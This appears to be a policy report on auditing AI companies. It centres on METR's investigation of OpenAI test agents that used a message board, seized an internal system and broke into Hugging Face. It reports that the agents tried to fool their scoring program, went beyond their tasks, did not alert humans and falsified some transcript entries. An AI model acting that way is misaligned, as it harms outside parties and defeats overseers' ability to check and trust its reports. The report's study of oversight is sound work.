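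### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, followed most of these steps. Wijk and colleagues reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July 2026 and published on 26 August. No regulator ordered the investigation. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis.

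The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the design of the test had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last one. The agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into OpenAI's systems, how good the company's investigation and planned repairs were, or how the behaviour had arisen in training.

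Nearly all the records the investigators read dated from the last week of the period OpenAI allowed. This probably explains why Representative Casar said they had seen records from the whole period, while Senator Blumenthal said they had seen one week.

The investigators were originally due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI invited them back twice, and their evidence improved a great deal between visits. The table shows how many transcripts (full records of what an agent did and reasoned) they had on each visit.

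| Visit | Transcripts | What the investigators could tell |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | They had too little information to draw confident conclusions. |
| 5–6 August | The same set, about 285 | It contained only a minority of the activity related to the attack. |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | It covered a little over 90% of agents' activity on their main message board. |

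The investigators discovered the gap in August by comparing the transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, with a copy of the message board that the agents had used. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of these to a transcript. OpenAI later traced six, and its own larger check suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied a much fuller set. An auditor needs a second source, such as the message board or the billing records in the Calder example, to find out what is missing from a set of records.

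The investigators found that many of the agents had impossible tasks and looked for ways to trick the program that scored them. Of the agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, although agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

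The investigators couldn't question the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask the company for data. They interviewed nine researchers in some depth. The agreed questions were about the agents, so the investigators had little reason to interview executives.

About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. These falsifications seemed to be small tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out others that they had missed. Most transcripts were far too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on AI agents for much of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and Wijk and colleagues say they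 might not have noticed if the model had lied to them.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI limited the public one to 30 quotations. OpenAI and the investigators exchanged drafts for more than three weeks, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they say they stand by their conclusions. A committee with subpoena power could ask for the private report and compare the two.

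A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have full control over what they publish and the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash in the US. METR had called for broader investigations that would trace misbehaviour to its causes in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that these could take weeks or months. The OpenAI investigation was quick partly because it didn't cover those causes.

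### OpenAI's account

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. Its account starts two months earlier and includes the warnings that the company received.

| Date in 2026 | What happened, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | Monitoring software raises an alarm. Staff trace it to agents in a hacking test, and those on call advise that the test doesn't have to stop. |
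| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks an internal system offline. Staff find that agents had taken control of it. |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, connects it to the attack and informs Hugging Face. |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from this report that the company had failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. It says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' communication.

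A legislator would want to know who made the decision on 27 June and whom they told. The investigators from METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine how OpenAI handled the incident, so a legislator can't use their report to check the company's answer. An overseer should ask whether OpenAI's outside advisers, who included the security firm CrowdStrike, examined that decision. The episode also shows that a claim like Calder's may offer little assurance, since OpenAI did monitor the test on 27 June and the alarm worked, but the test continued.

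The two reports differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI describes them as trying to solve their assigned tasks and says they inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions. Wijk and colleagues think that most wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, they estimate that around 60% had this as their main motive, while roughly 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. An AI model sorted the agents by motive, and nobody had time to check the results carefully. But the difference matters for prevention, because hiding the solutions wouldn't stop an agent that is trying to fool the scoring program.

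Redwood posted only a copy of the joint report and a short summary, so its report is not a third account. METR's work also informed OpenAI's report, and both the joint report and OpenAI's report depend on OpenAI's records. An overseer who finds the same fact in all three has something closer to one source than three. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it was published, so they can't vouch for the rest of it.

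### Four levels of assurance

Readers need a way to tell a brief visit from a thorough audit. In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes the auditing of AI companies, proposed four assurance levels. The higher the level, the more confident readers can be in the findings.

Level 1 is close to the best outside evaluations that companies already allow. Auditors work for a limited time, see some non-public information and take much of what the company tells them on trust. Levels 2 and 3 require increasing access to records, systems and staff, so auditors can check more of the company's claims themselves. At level 4, verification is continuous and is meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors, which could make it strong enough for countries to rely on in a treaty. AVERI recommends level 1 as a baseline for developers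 of advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

To check Calder's claim about training runs, a level 1 auditor might read the monitoring policy, watch a demonstration and check a few runs. The auditor would need deeper access to draw the sample from the billing records. To reach level 4, the auditor might need measurements directly from Calder's computing hardware, because a company that wanted to hide a run could also leave it out of the billing records.

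METR's work at OpenAI is hard to place on this scale because the investigators saw raw records that companies rarely show anyone, but only on a narrow subject and for six days.

### Evaluators who stay

A company can change its practices the week after an audit ends, but an embedded evaluator is still there to notice. On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman soon pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

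In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes Amodei on why Anthropic's own reports aren't enough. They run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

By December, the clearest result of the two pledges was that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, which Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). METR had also published a review of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, but the pledge did not prompt it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said work on the review had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

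"Begun working with" could describe a team with access to nearly everything or one person on a short visit. An overseer should ask both companies who the evaluators are, when they started, which systems and meetings are closed to them, whether they can publish findings the company dislikes, and whom they can tell if the company refuses them something.

In the November essay, Amodei called for a law requiring every leading AI company to accept embedded evaluators. According to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, the evaluators would judge whether a company's safety practices and risk controls are adequate, and confirm that they work as the company describes. They would therefore do more than check that a company follows its own rules, since those rules may be bad.

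Amodei also wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to carry out mandatory tests of the most advanced models, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He argues that even one company abandoning its voluntary commitments could endanger the public.

An embedded evaluator could check several of Anthropic's other promises. InfoCom reports that the company plans to try waiting 14 days after finishing an advanced model before using it in research on future ones. The company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow. Outsiders can see neither the wait nor the transfers, but an evaluator with access to the usage logs could find the first day researchers used the new model. She could also ask the transferred staff what they worked on last week, and check the six-week delay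 to Anthropic's next model in a few minutes by looking at the training schedule.

The proposal may not become law soon. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that AI legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans, and that the Democrats who take over Congress in January may get a cool response from the White House. Some critics want much more, including Representative Casar, who responded to the essay by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Embedded evaluators would also be useful under a ban, since someone would have to check that companies obeyed it.

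### What the law requires

Outside audits, including those in the White House accord, were still mostly voluntary at the end of 2026.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits of large AI developers from 2028. With yearly audits, an auditor can check in 2029 whether the company fixed what she found in 2028. But serious problems can develop between audits. OpenAI's agents went from their first message board to the attack on Hugging Face in about two months. Also, if the auditor checks only whether the company followed its own safety framework, a company with a vague framework will pass easily.

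California's public registry of auditors helps a committee find auditors and look up their records, but a listed auditor isn't necessarily competent, and the registry doesn't by itself oblige any company to hire one. The state's AI safety law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but a company that makes little use of them can comply by saying so.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, but it doesn't require an outside audit of the company. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the Act's voluntary code of practice agree to have independent evaluators test such models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. These are tests of models, so they would not necessarily reveal whether the company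 monitors its training runs. The European Commission can investigate further by demanding information. A different EU law, the Digital Services Act, already requires the largest online platforms to have a full independent audit every year.

### What auditors can't publish

METR's review of Anthropic shows how confidentiality can weaken a report even when the auditors have good access. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR's researchers analysed about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could give. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR said the company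 had removed some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

McCandlish said that Anthropic had "redacted a lot", and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other companies how to speed up, which would make the risks worse. This is plausible, but it means the public has to trust METR's conclusion without seeing much of the evidence behind it. The conclusion still deserves more weight than a statement by Anthropic alone, because METR saw the data and was free to disagree.

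Companies also have security reasons to limit what auditors see. Sensitive records could leak, and each outsider with broad access adds another account that a hacker could steal. OpenAI withheld some technical details of its test systems from the public version of METR's report to protect its intellectual property.

These are mostly reasons to control where auditors work and what they publish, and weaker reasons to stop an auditor from reading a log on the company's computers and premises. A company could also give the full report to a government body with secure storage and publish a shorter version. A member of that body could then confirm that the cuts removed only secrets and didn't change the meaning.

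The lack of standards may take longer to fix. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examined an OpenAI proposal for regulating advanced AI. It found that the proposal described the legal structure in much more detail than the measurement methods or the institutions that would assess companies. It concluded that most of what would make such a system work "has yet to be built".

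Financial auditors can compare a company's accounts with detailed rules on what counts as revenue. AI auditors have no such rule for what counts as a monitored training run, so two competent auditors could examine Calder and reach opposite conclusions. Until one exists, an auditor should publish her definition, the number of runs she checked and the test she applied, so that another auditor can repeat the work the following year.

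## What overseers gain and lose by asking hard questions

An auditor who publishes exactly what she tested makes her work easy to repeat, but she may lose the client. Other overseers also have interests that affect which questions they ask and how hard they press. An overseer can gradually come to serve the companies it oversees, which political scientists call capture. It can also attack a company to win public approval when a less dramatic question would have got a factual answer.

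### Grandstanding in Congress

The political scientist Ju Yeon Park has measured how much members of Congress use hearings to send political messages. In *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding* (2023), Park counts a statement as grandstanding if it praises or denounces a person or institution, takes a policy position on subjective grounds, or asks a question meant to embarrass or attack a witness.

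Park took 3,000 random paragraphs from House hearings held between 1997 and 2016. Online workers who had passed a test chose which of two paragraphs sounded more like grandstanding. A statistical model turned their 30,000 choices into a score for each paragraph. Park then trained software on most of these scores and used it to rate about a million statements from 0 to 100. On 300 paragraphs she had held back, the software's ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with the scores based on the workers' choices. The ratings are therefore good enough for averages but unreliable for a single remark.

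Park compared each member's terms with one another. When a member's average grandstanding score was one point higher, their vote share at the next election was about 0.07 percentage points higher. Most members' scores changed by 4.3 points or less between terms, which corresponds to at most 0.3 percentage points of the vote. Voters did not reward members for getting more bills through Congress. Political action committees (PACs), which collect and donate campaign money, ignored grandstanding but gave about $590,000 more to the most effective lawmakers than to the least effective.

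These are correlations, and something else that changed over time could explain them. Park found no link between grandstanding and the previous election's result, so members probably don't grandstand simply because they have become popular. But when she allowed for each member's own long-term trend, the results were mixed.

The link between speeches and votes was strongest in hearings where many members spoke, which Park uses as a sign of public interest, and was negative in the least prominent hearings. Televised hearings with a famous chief executive are among the most prominent, so members have the most to gain from speeches there.

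Questioning that gets a high score can still be worth the time. When Senator Warren confronted Jensen Huang with his earlier denial, she was attacking him, but she was also asking about a fact.

Park's *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021) found more grandstanding among minority members when one party controlled the government. Park argues that members make speeches when they have little power to legislate. House Democrats were in that position in 2026, when they could write to OpenAI but couldn't subpoena it. If she is right, some of them may ask more practical questions once they chair committees.

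Members of Congress grandstand more in hearings about problems than in hearings about solutions or how to carry them out, according to *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections* (Lewallen, Park and Theriault, 2024). A hearing on an AI break-in is about a problem, so it gives members a good occasion for a speech as well as specific facts to ask about.

### What committees learn from witnesses

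Ban, Park and You compiled records of 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018 for *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2022). Government officials made up a quarter of the witnesses, companies and trade associations about 15%, and think tanks and universities about 8%.

In House hearings since 1997, officials and researchers used the highest proportion of words that suggest analysis rather than anecdote, and private citizens and religious groups used the lowest. In testimony of average length, around 1,900 words, officials used about 32 more of these words than private citizens did. Counting words is a rough measure, because a chief executive who misleads a committee in technical language would score well.

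Committees choose witnesses partly for political reasons. When the president's party doesn't control Congress, committees call relatively fewer officials and more people from think tanks and universities. Democrats will run Congress under a Republican president from January 2027, so they may be tempted to overlook the staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, who test AI models for the government.

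Congress also has less technical help than it once did. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which gave members scientific advice. Ban and colleagues found that the committees that had relied most on Congress's own experts called far fewer scientific and technical witnesses afterwards. Members may need experts on their staff to know which outside experts to invite.

### Campaign money and data centres

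Two political networks with AI money spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and details about the backers come from the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
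|---|---|---|
| Main backers | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm has a stake in OpenAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, which gave half of the $80 million raised by one of its groups, and donors whose names aren't public |
| Aim | Light national rules | Stricter rules |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

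OpenAI and Anthropic stress they are independent of these groups. Meta also announced $65 million for state races, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Public First spent $15 million to help him, so money alone can't explain why he lost. But any legislator can see that sponsoring an AI law may bring millions of dollars of hostile advertising. The threat is greatest in primaries, where fewer people vote. Primaries had received about 74% of AI groups' spending on federal candidates by late October, according to CNBC figures in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Leading the Future's strategy was to run ads about issues such as immigration,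 so voters may not have known that AI investors were paying for them.

Support can also create a conflict of interest. Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI and narrowly won her primary, was one of the main beneficiaries of Public First. She wants federal transparency rules, which would bind Anthropic too, and there is no evidence that she has gone easy on the company. Still, she has a reason to press OpenAI harder than Anthropic. Representative Jimmy Panetta, who received nearly $600,000 in support from Leading the Future's Democratic arm, has a reason to press Anthropic harder.

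Political money has limited influence. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Brockman dropped a second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. Public opinion also favours a tough approach, since 64% of Americans said in a September poll that AI was developing "too fast", according to AP.

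Local investment can make a legislator more or less willing to ask hard questions. A data centre brings construction work and tax revenue, so she may not want to embarrass the company building one in her district. But it can also raise electricity bills, and 43 cities voted in 2026 to restrict new data centres.

### Regulators' careers, budgets and superiors

Regulators don't need campaign donations, but some will later want jobs in the industry. In 2018 the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. An official can also impress future employers by being tough. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private law firms had generally pursued their cases more aggressively.

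Officials who oversee AI have also taken jobs at AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. There is no sign that she favoured the company while in government, but her former colleagues now know that AI companies hire people in their position.

Budgets limit how many questions a regulator can follow up. The FTC had roughly $425 million in 2024, or about $1.2 million a day, to police most of the American economy. OpenAI's search of its own old test data cost more than $500,000 a day, over 40% of the FTC's daily budget.

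Regulators also have political superiors. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order it had imposed a year earlier on Rytr, an AI writing service, after President Trump, in his AI plan, told the agency to review such orders. The White House also gave Huang guidance before his interview with the House committees. But political direction has limits. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California and the FTC stepped up their investigations just as companies began to adopt Trump's plan for self-regulation. California's attorney general is elected by the state's voters and doesn't work for the president.

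### Evaluators who need an invitation

Third-party evaluators mostly work where a company lets them. If a report embarrasses the company, the evaluators may not get to test its next model. Some, such as the security company Irregular, are also businesses that have AI developers as customers.

METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it accepts free use of their models. Not being paid gives it one less reason to please the companies, but it still depends on them for access. METR also publishes some of the terms it works under. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, it disclosed that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. Readers can take those terms into account when they judge the report, but an evaluator who signs the same terms without disclosing them will seem more independent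 than she is.

Britain's AI Security Institute is publicly funded, so it doesn't depend on fees. But companies give it early access voluntarily, and under its published approach it releases only selected results and keeps the details of its tests confidential. It has a good reason for the secrecy, since developers could otherwise train a model to pass the tests, but the secrecy also means outsiders can't tell whether the institute has held back a result that a company disliked.

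### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Non-profits that criticise AI companies may face legal demands. By October 2025 at least seven critics of OpenAI had received subpoenas connected with Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The non-profits called the subpoenas overly broad and a form of intimidation.

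Nathan Calvin works for Encode, a group that had criticised OpenAI's restructuring and worked on SB 53, California's AI safety law. In a post quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #15*, he says a sheriff's deputy came to his door at dinner time with a subpoena for his private communications about the bill. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, says OpenAI wanted to know about every former employee and congressional office his group had spoken to (Landymore, *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*).

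OpenAI's Jason Kwon denied that the company was trying to silence anyone. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he said that Encode had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit, that OpenAI wanted to find conflicts of interest or links to competitors, and that sheriffs routinely deliver subpoenas. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the main goal was to learn who funded the groups and whether those funders owned shares in competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

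O'Leary's question is fair, and an overseer who relies on a non-profit's research should ask it too. But a list of funders would have been enough to answer it, so OpenAI didn't need Calvin's messages about a bill. Johnston says his group had never taken money from Musk and would have told OpenAI so if asked.

He also says that insurance brokers refused to cover the Midas Project after the news coverage. Overseers lose too, because a former employee may avoid talking to a non-profit if OpenAI could later obtain its notes. An overseer who hears of such a person through a non-profit should offer to speak to her directly.

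### A trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Auditors usually have the most obvious conflict of interest, since the companies they check choose and pay them. *Truth-telling by third-party auditors and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a way to change this in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who had to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. Auditors could lose their licence for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

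The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants over two years. About half of the plants continued to hire their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements.
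- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits. The new system cut this rate by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

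Plants with the new audits also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Other evidence from the second year suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. The trial shows that licences and a three-year limit hadn't been enough while plants still chose and paid their auditors.

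A second experiment by the same researchers raised government inspections from about two to four a year. In the preliminary results, reported in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), inspectors cited more plants for violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly. The researchers think this was because an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty.

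### Which parts could work for AI

Central payment would be the easiest to copy. AI companies could pay a fee, set in advance, into a fund run by a regulator, and the fund would pay the auditors.

Repeat checks should also work. If an auditor has examined 60 training runs at Calder AI, the invented company, a second team could re-examine 12 of them without telling her which ones. In Gujarat, engineers could return to the same chimney within a couple of weeks, but an AI company may have deleted the logs or shut down the model by then, as OpenAI did with the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The company would have to keep the logs and the model until the second team finishes.

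Assigning auditors at random is harder, because few people can audit an AI company and some of them have worked for its competitors. Each new auditor also learns secrets that could leak. Even so, drawing lots among four or five qualified firms would stop a company from choosing the most lenient one.

Paying for accuracy requires someone to know the right answer. Auditors in Gujarat had numerical limits and instruments to measure against them, while AI auditors have no agreed definition of a monitored training run. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which whoever hires the auditor secretly changes something and sees whether she reports it. A regulator could arrange with one senior person at Calder for a few harmless runs to go unmonitored, then pay the auditor a bonus for finding them.

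Even accurate AI audits may achieve little without penalties. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity.

There are also too few leading AI companies to divide into two groups and repeat the trial. Illinois, which will require annual audits from 2028, could instead have a second team check a random selection of each company's claims. If auditors know that only some subjects are eligible for a second check, the state could compare their error rates on those subjects and on the others. Such a test would need the regulator's help, which the Gujarat researchers had from the start. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the regulator approved the changes and joined the study team.

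### When cooperation gets more

A hostile overseer may learn less than a friendly one. OpenAI invited METR's investigators back twice and gave them about 1,000 more transcripts after they found a gap in the first set. No law required OpenAI to do either, and it might have refused if the investigators had begun by accusing it of hiding evidence.

American aviation relies on cooperation. Since 1976, pilots and other staff have been able to report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. The regulator limits penalties for people who promptly report their unintentional violations. NASA has received more than two million reports, many about near misses that an inspector would probably never have discovered.

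Aviation also shows how cooperation can fail. The regulator let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 Max, partly because they knew the aircraft best. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators blamed Boeing and weak oversight. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite recommended in 1992 that regulators start with persuasion and move to penalties if it fails. This approach gives a company a reason to cooperate early, but only if it believes the penalties will follow.

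Overseers also need people who understand the technology, and many of those people come from the industry. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A ban on hiring people from the industry would reduce conflicts of interest, but it might leave the institute unable to tell a good answer from a bad one.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

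| Problem | Remedy | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Members make speeches instead of asking questions | Staff lawyers question the witness first, in private | Moderate. Cases such as Watergate support it, and Park's results suggest that a smaller audience helps, but nobody seems to have run a trial. |
| Campaign money favours one company | Before asking questions, each member says how much AI-backed groups have spent for or against them | Weak. It is cheap but untested, and some donors remain secret. |
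| Officials want jobs in the industry | A waiting period before they can take one | Mixed. Future jobs make some officials lenient and others tougher. |
| Regulators have too little money | Fees on AI companies | Moderate. Financial and drug regulators use fees, but may come to depend on the companies that pay them. |
| Evaluators need a company's goodwill | A contractual right to publish | Mostly common sense. It doesn't stop the company from refusing access next time. |
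| Companies choose and pay their auditors | Pooled fees, random assignment and repeat checks | The strongest, though it comes from one trial in another industry. |

Under American cooling-off rules, many senior officials can't lobby their old agency for a year after they leave, but they can usually take a job at a company straight away. A longer ban would make government work less attractive to engineers, who can earn far more elsewhere. A less restrictive rule, which already applies to federal officials, requires them to step aside from matters that affect a company once they start discussing a job there. Evaluators and auditors could adopt the same rule for their own staff.

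An evaluator's right to publish means little if the company can remove anything "confidential", because that word can cover nearly everything. The contract should list the kinds of secrets the company may cut, such as model designs or instructions for an attack, and set a deadline for the company's comments. It should also let the evaluator announce that she has stopped work and explain why. Otherwise the company could end an awkward evaluation by withdrawing her access, and nobody outside would know the evaluation had taken place.
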